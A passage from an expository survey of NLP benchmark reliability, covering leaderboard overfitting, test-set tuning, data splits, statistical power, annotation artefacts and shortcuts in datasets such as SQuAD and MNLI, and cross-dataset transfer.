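Both replications needed new data, which could have differed in distribution from the original. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, avoids this problem by randomly splitting each contest's test examples into a public and a private set. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which set each belongs to. They see only their public score during the contest, and the private score decides the winner. Because the split is random, a public score that is consistently higher than the private one points to overfitting.

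*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 33 of these, the public and private scores agreed closely across all entries. In the other, the organisers confirmed that they had not divided the data at random.

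Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10% of submissions in each contest. In the four contests with the most submissions, public and private scores differed by about one point at most. The leaders did better on the public data in one of these contests, on predicting insurance purchases, and better on the private data in another, on speech recognition.

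Finally, they calculated how often gaps of each size would arise from the random division of the test set alone. Large gaps were more common than that in most of the four contests. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions, made before the teams had seen any scores. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, so some probably occurred. But these contests had from about 160,000 to well over a million test examples, enough to detect gaps too small to matter in practice. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of such contests, says its authors were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting Roelofs and colleagues found.

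Five of the 34 contests did have large average gaps. One was the contest with the faulty division. Of the other four, three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples. SQuAD nearly meets this with 9,533, but its questions come from just 46 articles, so, as with the brain recordings, the number of examples may overstate how much independent data it has.

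The two kinds of evidence complement each other because the Kaggle comparison is cleaner, but only SQuAD had years of attention from a whole research field. Neither showed large overfitting, and the previous section gave some likely reasons, such as the similarity of competing models.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

No one knows how often competitors in either case used test scores to choose their settings. In the experiment introduced in the previous section, Fregonara and colleagues made sure that this happened every time. They point out that real projects do something similar. For example, the developers of BERT and RoBERTa chose their best models on GLUE's development data and reported results on the same data.

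In each run, Fregonara and colleagues picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score from the same 30 trained models. The difference between the two models' test scores therefore measures only the effect of choosing by test score. The experiment covered the three GLUE tasks, the image collection CIFAR-10, and MNIST-1D, a small benchmark for controlled experiments. For each of the five datasets, they trained eight kinds of model in 30 runs, with 30 settings per run, for a total of 36,000 models.

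The last two columns of the table show how many of the 28 pairs of models changed order. The second-to-last column compares the rankings after test-set tuning and after validation tuning within the same run. The last column compares the rankings from two ordinary runs, without test-set tuning.

| Dataset | Average inflation, points | Range across models | Pairs reordered by test-set tuning | Pairs reordered between ordinary runs |
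|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 1.8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| MRPC | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| CoLA | 0.6 | 0.2–0.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| MNIST-1D | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The inflation was greatest on RTE, the smallest of the three language datasets, and least on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, the inflation was less than the standard deviation of the model's score across ordinary runs.

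Test-set tuning hardly changed the rankings when results were averaged over the 30 runs, but a leaderboard entry usually records a single run. Within single runs, tuning reordered two to four pairs on the language tasks. Repeating the experiment with a different data split and new random settings reordered about twice as many, so chance is at least as much of a concern as test-set tuning.

Fregonara and colleagues also tested the models chosen on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected to match the original. Models selected using the CIFAR-10 test images had scored higher on those images than models selected without them. On CIFAR-10.1 they did no better, and any difference was within ordinary noise.

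Even when tuning uses only validation data, a long search can end with a setting that does worse on new data than one it found earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no such effect in about 60% of the tuning runs it analysed.

### Part-of-speech taggers on reshuffled data

Even without overfitting, a small lead may depend on the particular way the data was divided. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, studied this in part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For years, researchers had compared English taggers on the same sections of the *Wall Street Journal* in the Penn Treebank collection. Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best result of its time, and got six to run.

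On the standard division of the data they reproduced the published ranking. To check each lead, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the words that one tagger labels correctly and the other doesn't. If the taggers are equally good, each should win about half of these words. With *b* wins for one and *c* for the other, the usual form of the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Every lead on the Penn Treebank passed.

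Gorman and Bedrick then randomly divided the sentences into new training, development and test sets and retrained all six taggers. They did this 20 times, then repeated the process on OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with new labels. The table shows how often each tagger was significantly better than its predecessor, after correcting for multiple tests.

| Newer tagger and predecessor | Lead on standard division, points | Penn Treebank, out of 20 | OntoNotes, out of 20 |
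|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

On the standard division, the Stanford tagger led LAPOS by about 170 words out of 129,654. That lead was significant in only one of the 40 reshuffles, and in 16 of them the Stanford tagger was behind. NLP4J's lead over the Stanford tagger was only half as large on the standard division, yet it held up in almost every reshuffle. The standard division exaggerated the first gain and understated the second, and nobody could have known this from the leaderboard. McNemar's test didn't help, because it compares two taggers that are already trained and treats every word as independent evidence, so it can't show how the results would change with different training sentences.

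Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, reanalysed the same six taggers with a Bayesian method that estimates the probability that one tagger is better than another. They counted two taggers as equivalent if their scores differed by less than about 0.2 points. By that definition, the Stanford tagger and LAPOS had an 82% chance of being equivalent, while Flair had about an 80% chance of beating every other tagger. The oldest and newest taggers really are different, but three of the successive "best" systems between them were roughly tied.

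Gorman and Bedrick recommended using random divisions in addition to the standard one. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random divisions are also too optimistic. They tested models for seven tasks on new samples of similar text and measured what share of a random guesser's errors each model avoided. A part-of-speech tagger avoided 96.2% on random divisions of the *Wall Street Journal* data but 92.7% on articles from the Xinhua news agency. Removing the tagger's final layer, which takes neighbouring labels into account, lowered its result on random divisions to 95.2% but raised its result on Xinhua to 93.0%, reversing the ranking of the two versions.

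Søgaard and colleagues regard Xinhua as the same kind of text because any user would expect a news tagger to work on it. By Miller and colleagues' stricter standard, it is a different source, labelled by different people, so some of the drop is due to a distribution gap. The reversal still shows that a one-point gain that is consistent across random splits of one newspaper may not hold on another.

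Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, stressed another reason for the optimism, which is that shuffling individual sentences puts parts of the same article into both the training and test sets. Gorman and Bedrick had already noticed this. The word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article but only once in the standard test set, and shuffling evens out such differences. SQuAD avoids the problem because the Stanford group divided it by article.

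Van der Goot also compared 100 random papers from a leading NLP conference in 2010 with 100 from 2020. The share that had tried fewer than four new models on the test data fell from half to a quarter. This is partly because researchers training neural networks now use the development set to decide when to stop training, which leaves them no untouched data for comparing versions. Van der Goot proposes setting aside a fourth portion of the data, used only to decide when to stop.

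### Gains too small to measure

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference. It rises with the size of the test set, the size of the difference and the share of examples on which the two models being compared agree. Researchers usually want power of at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that common benchmarks could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain that papers claimed.

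| Benchmark | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain, points | Average claimed gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (inference, matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

The SQuAD 2.0 average is biased upward because it includes only leaderboard entries that were significantly better than earlier ones. On MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed gain was much smaller than the test set could reliably detect, and Card and colleagues suggest that it may be time to retire both. They also estimate that only 46% of published comparisons on GLUE had enough statistical power.

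Low power makes researchers miss real gains and makes the gains they do find look too large. If MRPC's test set has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.62 points, for example, a measured gain must reach roughly 1.1 points to be significant. A new model with a true advantage of 0.63 points reaches that threshold only if its measured gain is, by chance, nearly twice its true one. If papers report only significant results, their gains will shrink on new data even if nobody has fitted anything to the test set, so a smaller gain in a replication is not by itself evidence of overfitting.

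The SQuAD replication suggests how large a gain must be before one can trust it. Miller and colleagues published new Wikipedia scores for 104 models, including five from another contest. No model that led another by more than 2.3 F1 on the original test set fell behind it on the new one. Leads of one or two points usually held, but not always. For example, the September version of MARS led HierAtt by 1.7 points on the original test set but trailed it by 1.2 on the new one. The top five models were spread over half a point on the original test set and about 0.1 on the new one. The rise from Match-LSTM to XLNet was 21.4 points on the old questions and 18.9 on the new ones, so nearly nine-tenths of it was real progress on this kind of question. For records set by half a point or less, the replication is too imprecise to show whether there was any progress.

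## Dataset artefacts and the shortcuts models learn from them

A shortcut is a rule that uses a dataset artefact to reach the right answer without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Miller and colleagues wrote their new Wikipedia questions by the same procedure as the originals, which made the comparison fair but limited what it could show about shortcuts. If the procedure left artefacts in 2016, it probably did so again, and a model that relied on them would score well on both test sets.

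### Word matching in SQuAD

SQuAD's question writers could see the paragraph they were asking about, and although they couldn't copy and paste, their questions still reuse its wording. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found in *Beat the AI* that the longest run of words a SQuAD question shares with its paragraph is three words on average.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives an example of a question that can be answered with a shortcut. A paragraph mentions building activity in many palaces and churches, then lists three of them with dates, ending with "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". The question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. A careful reader would connect the dates with the earlier remark about building, but a model can answer without understanding the paragraph, because "when" calls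 for a date and the one next to the church's name is correct.

Weissenborn and colleagues designed a simple system, FastQA, around the rule of finding something of the right type near words from the question. A plain recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, scored 58.2 F1 on the development set. When they marked each paragraph word that also appeared in the question, the score rose to 71.8. With a few more refinements, FastQA reached 77.1 on the hidden test set in December 2016. BiDAF, which compares questions with paragraphs in a much more elaborate way, had 77.3.

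They then read some of FastQA's answers. The rule could account for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence, because the rule and real understanding often lead to the same correct answer. For example, when asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA gave the date of the record high.

FastQA also did well on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN news stories, where it scored 55.7 F1, against 48.3 for the best earlier system. A gain can therefore carry over to another dataset simply because the same shortcut works there.

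Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested SQuAD models on paragraphs where word matching leads to the wrong answer. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the procedure was:

1. Replace key words in the question, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
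2. Pick a fake answer of roughly the right type, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 development questions, with and without an added distractor sentence. The models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 46.6 with a randomly chosen distractor, and to 36.4 with whichever distractor hurt each model most. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random distractor. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the distractor.

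Training on distractors didn't solve the problem. A BiDAF model trained with them scored 70.4 on the test with the most harmful distractors, up from 34.8 without that training. But when Jia and Liang moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar fake answers.

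### Telltale words in inference data

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers built the two large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI) by giving crowdworkers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A crowd worker had to write a sentence that was definitely false about this scene, and wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negation is an easy way to do this, and many other workers used it too, so "not", "no" and "nobody" became signs of contradiction. A model that has learned this can correctly label the worker's sentence a contradiction without seeing the premise.

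Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such clues predict the label by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it labelled 53.9% correctly, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

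Some of the clues may come from the instructions given to workers. SNLI's guidelines illustrated entailment with the example of dogs running through a field and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the data. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words and a neutral one by adding a reason or purpose.

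A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect clues that depend on comparing the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked at one of these, the overlap in wording. They wrote down three rules that a model might learn, each of which often works and sometimes fails:

| Rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis ... | Premise where the rule fails | Hypothesis |
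|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

MNLI's training set contains little evidence against these rules. It has 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn them as an exception and still apply the rule elsewhere.

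McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples each. The rules give the right answer in only half of the examples. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly perfect on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every example like the one about the doctors and the lawyer wrong. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS and did about equally well on both halves, while three linguists averaged 97% overall.

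*UNMASK* (2026) reports similar results for BERT over three training runs, with scores of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the examples that break the three rules, in the order of the table. Of the training methods tested that discouraged shortcuts without harming performance on entailment, the best raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%.

BERT's failure on HANS seems to come more from its training data than from its architecture. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled some of those types correctly but failed completely on others, so it had learned something beyond the templates without fully learning the general principle.

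### Missing and scrambled input

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained a BERT model on each of five question-answering datasets and then damaged the test questions or paragraphs. They converted the other four datasets to the format of SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Intact | Sentences shuffled | First half of question | First word only | No question |
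|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

The Natural Questions model kept more than two-thirds of its score when it saw only the first word of each question. That word is sometimes enough to find the answer. A crude program that returned the first person mentioned if the question began with "who", the first date if it began with "when", and so on, scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD.

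Other figures in the table are weaker evidence of poor reading than they seem. The SQuAD model scored 49.5 without seeing the question mainly because it declined to answer, which is the correct response when a question is unanswerable. Shuffling the sentences doesn't stop a person from finding an answer contained in one of them, so a small drop in score doesn't prove that a model reads poorly.

Sen and Saffari also replaced 90% of the answers to SQuAD's answerable training questions with random pieces of text. The resulting model still scored 32.1 F1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training. They take this as a sign that some questions are trivial, but the other 10% still gave the model thousands of correct answers to learn from, and the random errors had no common pattern for it to learn instead.

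They also tested negation by turning questions like "Who was the Norse leader?" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" and checking whether models still gave the original answer, which would now be wrong. The Natural Questions model usually did, scoring 68.9 F1 against the original answers. The SQuAD model scored only 2.0, probably because it had learned to decline questions containing "n't", 85% of which were unanswerable in its training data. This artefact made it look better at understanding negation than the other models.

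### When a shortcut creates a gain

None of this settles whether a gain on the leaderboard is specific to the dataset. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a shortcut can solve 40 of them. Method A scores 70 and method B scores 76. Here are two ways in which that could come about, with invented numbers:

| Situation | Method | Right, of 40 shortcut questions | Right, of 60 other questions | Score |
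|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exploit the shortcut fully | A | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| | B | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| B exploits the shortcut better | A | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| | B | 40 | 36 | 76 |

The leaderboard is identical in both situations. If both methods exploit the shortcut fully, it adds the same 40 points to each, and B's lead comes entirely from the other questions. On a benchmark without the artefact, that lead would grow, with B scoring 60% and the other method 50%. If B is only better at exploiting the shortcut, its lead would disappear on that benchmark. Shortcuts therefore make scores a poor measure of the skill, but they create a false gain only if they help one method more than another.

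Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it didn't, then scored three leading methods on each group.

| Method | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
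| DIIN's lead over DAM | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

All three methods did much worse on the hard examples but kept the same ranking, and DIIN's lead over DAM was more than three times as large on MNLI's hard examples as on its easy ones. So the telltale words did not create this lead, and if anything they made it look smaller. But the check covers only clues in the hypothesis, so some of DIIN's lead could still come from overlap between the two sentences.

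The four models' ranking on MNLI only partly matched their ranking on HANS. BERT had the highest MNLI score, 84.1%, and also did least badly on the HANS examples that break the word-overlap rule. SPINN, which uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence, had the lowest MNLI score, 67.0%, ten points behind ESIM, but did better than ESIM on the other two kinds of rule-breaking example.

Distractors also changed the ranking of SQuAD models. An ensemble of ReasoNet models led a single Mnemonic Reader model by 2.6 F1 on the original questions but trailed it by 6.2 with a random distractor. Across all 16 models in Jia and Liang's results, Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores works out at 0.45, or 0.37 without the very weak logistic regression baseline. Jia and Liang suspect that a component of Mnemonic Reader that links distant parts of a paragraph helped it find the real evidence, though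 this strength barely showed on the original questions.

### Writing questions that defeat a model

One way to keep workers' habits from leaving clues that a model can use is to accept only questions that the model gets wrong. Bartolo and colleagues did this with SQuAD's procedure. A worker wrote a question about a Wikipedia paragraph and marked the answer, and a model trained on SQuAD tried to answer it. If the model's answer overlapped with the worker's by more than 40% F1, the worker had to try again. Other workers then checked that people could answer the test questions.

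The group built three datasets of 12,000 questions each, one against each of three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT). The longest run of words shared by question and passage fell from an average of three to about two, and more questions required combining facts or recognising a paraphrase.

To test how useful such questions are as training data, they trained each method on either 10,000 of them or 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same paragraphs. They then tested the trained methods on SQuAD, on Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, and on DROP, another dataset whose makers used BiDAF as an adversary. The table gives F1 scores.

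| Method | Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | Ordinary | 54.3 | 38.7 | 8.6 |
| BiDAF | Written against BiDAF | 20.9 | 28.7 | 12.4 |
| BiDAF | Written against RoBERTa | 20.2 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 82.7 | 68.2 | 28.9 |
| BERT | Written against BiDAF | 80.6 | 69.8 | 50.6 |
| BERT | Written against RoBERTa | 71.7 | 62.4 | 47.4 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
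| RoBERTa | Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| RoBERTa | Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

Training BERT and RoBERTa only on questions written to fool BiDAF lowered their SQuAD scores by two or three points, but raised their scores slightly on Natural Questions and by 16 to 22 points on DROP. Questions written to fool RoBERTa, a stronger model, were less useful on every test. BiDAF learned very little from any of the harder questions. Adding the harder questions to the full SQuAD training set, instead of using them alone, improved BERT and RoBERTa on the harder tests without lowering their SQuAD scores.

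However, when a dataset's questions are written to beat a particular model, part of their difficulty is specific to that one trained model. The BERT model used to collect the questions scored zero in exact match by design, but copies of it that differed only in the random elements of training averaged 19% on the test questions. Newer models can also find the questions easier. RoBERTa eventually reached 73.2 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the 78.5 of a typical crowdworker.

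The choice of opponent can determine which model scores higher. After training on all the data together, RoBERTa beat BERT by 3.1 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF and by 2.9 on those written against BERT, but lost by 1.5 on those written against RoBERTa. The reversal is small, but it means that a dataset collected in this way can produce a gain specific to that dataset, because its questions target the opponent's weaknesses rather than those of other models. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models as opponents at once.

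Researchers have applied the same idea to natural language inference. Workers built the ANLI dataset over three rounds by writing hypotheses to fool strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis do poorly on ANLI but well on SNLI and MNLI.

### Shortcuts and current language models

Large language models can answer inference questions without any training on MNLI, so one might expect them to be less dependent on its artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them by deleting every noun from both sentences, which leaves many examples that people can't label. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

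share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (intact score − chance)

On MNLI, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% with intact sentences and about 68% without any nouns, so it kept 63% of its advantage over chance. All the systems that answered directly, including an older RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both, with 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

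To rule out memory of the test questions, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words like "not", the pattern reversed in all seven models tested this way. The models evidently use the clues, but they can also do the task properly, since they scored 93% to 98% on intact sentences that avoided these clues. The exact percentages are uncertain because most labels were checked by only one volunteer and the two styles differed in length as well as in clues.

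MNLI can also hide a real difference between models. The larger of two OLMo 3 models trained on the same data led the smaller by only half a point on MNLI (89.3% to 88.8%), but by ten points on ANLI (61.6% to 51.4%). Artefacts may not be the only reason for the small gap on MNLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. A model already close to the limit set by disputed labels has little room to improve its score.

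Benchmarks for current models often use multiple-choice questions, whose options can give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, it got 41%, four times the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such machine-written options are easier to recognise. The way the options were written may therefore have left clues to the answer, as it did with the sentences SNLI's crowdworkers wrote.

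However, a model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not always using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found both kinds of reasoning in 12 language models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of questions correctly on ARC, a school science benchmark, when it was given only the answer options. They read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote while answering. When a model tried to guess the missing question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.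 A written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Still, a high score on the options alone isn't enough reason to reject a benchmark.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed test can still put models in the right order, so they compared rankings directly. They gave models the questions without the options and used another language model to check each answer against the reference. Several models changed places in the ranking. Shortcuts in the options could explain this, but so could a difference between recognising a right answer and producing one.

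## How models trained on one dataset perform on others

A leaderboard tests a model on the kind of data it was trained on, but people who use the model usually have other documents and ask other questions. To find out how well it works on other data, researchers test it on a different dataset without training it further. Below, a model's "home" score is its score on the dataset it was trained on.

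### Ten datasets for reading comprehension

*MULTIQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) ran this test on ten question-answering datasets. It compared BERT with DocQA, a recurrent network that builds on BiDAF, using 75,000 training questions from each of the larger datasets so that differences in size couldn't explain the results. The table gives exact match for BERT, with scores on the dataset it was trained on in bold. NewsQA's questions are about CNN articles, and HotpotQA's require combining Wikipedia paragraphs. SearchQA and this version of TriviaQA pair quiz questions with snippets from Google results.

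| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | **78.0** | 31.8 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | **46.0** | 8.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | **24.2** | 19.6 | 37.3 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 5.2 | **52.2** | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 39.2 | **60.7** |

BERT scores 46.0 on NewsQA when trained on NewsQA and 31.8 when trained on SQuAD, which is 31% lower. That gap is typical. For each target dataset, Talmor and Berant took the best score from training on another dataset, and on average it was 31.5% below the score from training on the target. This comparison is favourable because someone with a new kind of question doesn't know in advance which dataset will transfer best, and some transfer much worse. On SQuAD, a model trained on SearchQA gets less than a third of the score of one trained on SQuAD.

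The losses are smallest between similar datasets, such as the two sets of quiz questions. Talmor and Berant attribute the losses to differences in the documents, the wording of the questions and the reasoning required. They could isolate the effect of the documents in TriviaQA, which pairs the same questions with several sets of documents. A model trained and tested with Google snippets scored 60.7, while one trained on the same questions with Wikipedia pages scored 48.4 on the snippets.

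A low score on unfamiliar data doesn't always mean a model lacks the ability. Each WikiHop question is a name paired with a relation from a database, instead of a sentence. No BERT model trained on just one other dataset scored above 12.6 on WikiHop. After further training on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples, such models scored about 50, mainly because they had learned what the questions looked like.

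Later language models also improve less when they are trained on a different dataset from the one they are tested on. *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (2025) reports how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked a correct passage first, after training on Natural Questions or on MS MARCO, another collection of search queries. On Natural Questions, the model scored 43.5% with no training for the task, 62.0% after training on MS MARCO and 76.2% after training on Natural Questions. On MS MARCO, it scored 13.1% with no training for the task, 18.2% after training on Natural Questions and 29.1% after training on MS MARCO. Training on MS MARCO therefore produced 57% of the improvement on Natural Questions that training on Natural Questions itself did, while training on Natural Questions produced 32% of the improvement on MS MARCO that training on MS MARCO did.

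Training on one dataset can even harm performance on another. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) tested language models on finding relations between people, places and organisations in text. Scores dropped by 20 to 30 points on two datasets and about 10 on a third. Models trained on one of these datasets, NYT, did worse on another, TACRED-RE, than models given no examples. According to the paper, errors in NYT's labels may be the cause.

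Sometimes datasets differ in what counts as a right answer. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) used five sets of exam questions that teachers had sorted by the kind of thinking required. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1, when trained and tested on the same set, and its scores fell by 0.28 on average on the other sets. The sorting is partly a matter of judgement, so even a model that perfectly imitated one teacher would lose points when scored against another teacher's labels.

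### Changing only the text

Talmor and Berant's datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused a particular drop. Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the paragraphs. Besides the new Wikipedia questions, they collected about 10,000 questions on each of three other sources: *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

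The SQuAD models' F1 scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times* questions, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers answered samples of the same questions themselves, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The new questions were therefore at most a little harder for people, and most of the drop on Reddit and Amazon came from the models' limitations.

It is less clear what those limitations were. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had more of the question types that models already found difficult on SQuAD. They calculated each model's SQuAD score on each type of answer, then weighted those scores by how common each type was in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted a drop of only 2 to 3 points. Differences in grammar between the question and the answer sentence predicted a drop of 1.9 points, and the kind of reasoning required predicted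 almost none. Faulty questions don't explain the drop on Amazon either, since removing them lowered the models' average score by 0.09 points.

### Why lower scores need not mean smaller gains

To see whether the better models kept their lead, we need the slope of the line relating scores on the new set to scores on SQuAD, because a drop of 17.4 points could occur whether or not they did. The slope was 1.02 for the *New York Times*, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon. A model ten points ahead on SQuAD was therefore about 10, 12 and 14 points ahead on these sets, on average, and the weaker models lost the most.

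The table compares AllenNLP's version of BiDAF with the BERT-Large baseline. The last column shows the share of the gap between BiDAF's score and a perfect 100 that BERT closed.

| Test set | BiDAF, F1 | BERT, F1 | Gain, points | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 92.7 | 15.5 | 68% |
| New Wikipedia | 76.5 | 90.8 | 14.3 | 61% |
| *New York Times* | 73.8 | 90.6 | 16.8 | 64% |
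| Reddit | 59.6 | 81.2 | 21.6 | 53% |
| Amazon | 56.2 | 80.8 | 24.6 | 56% |

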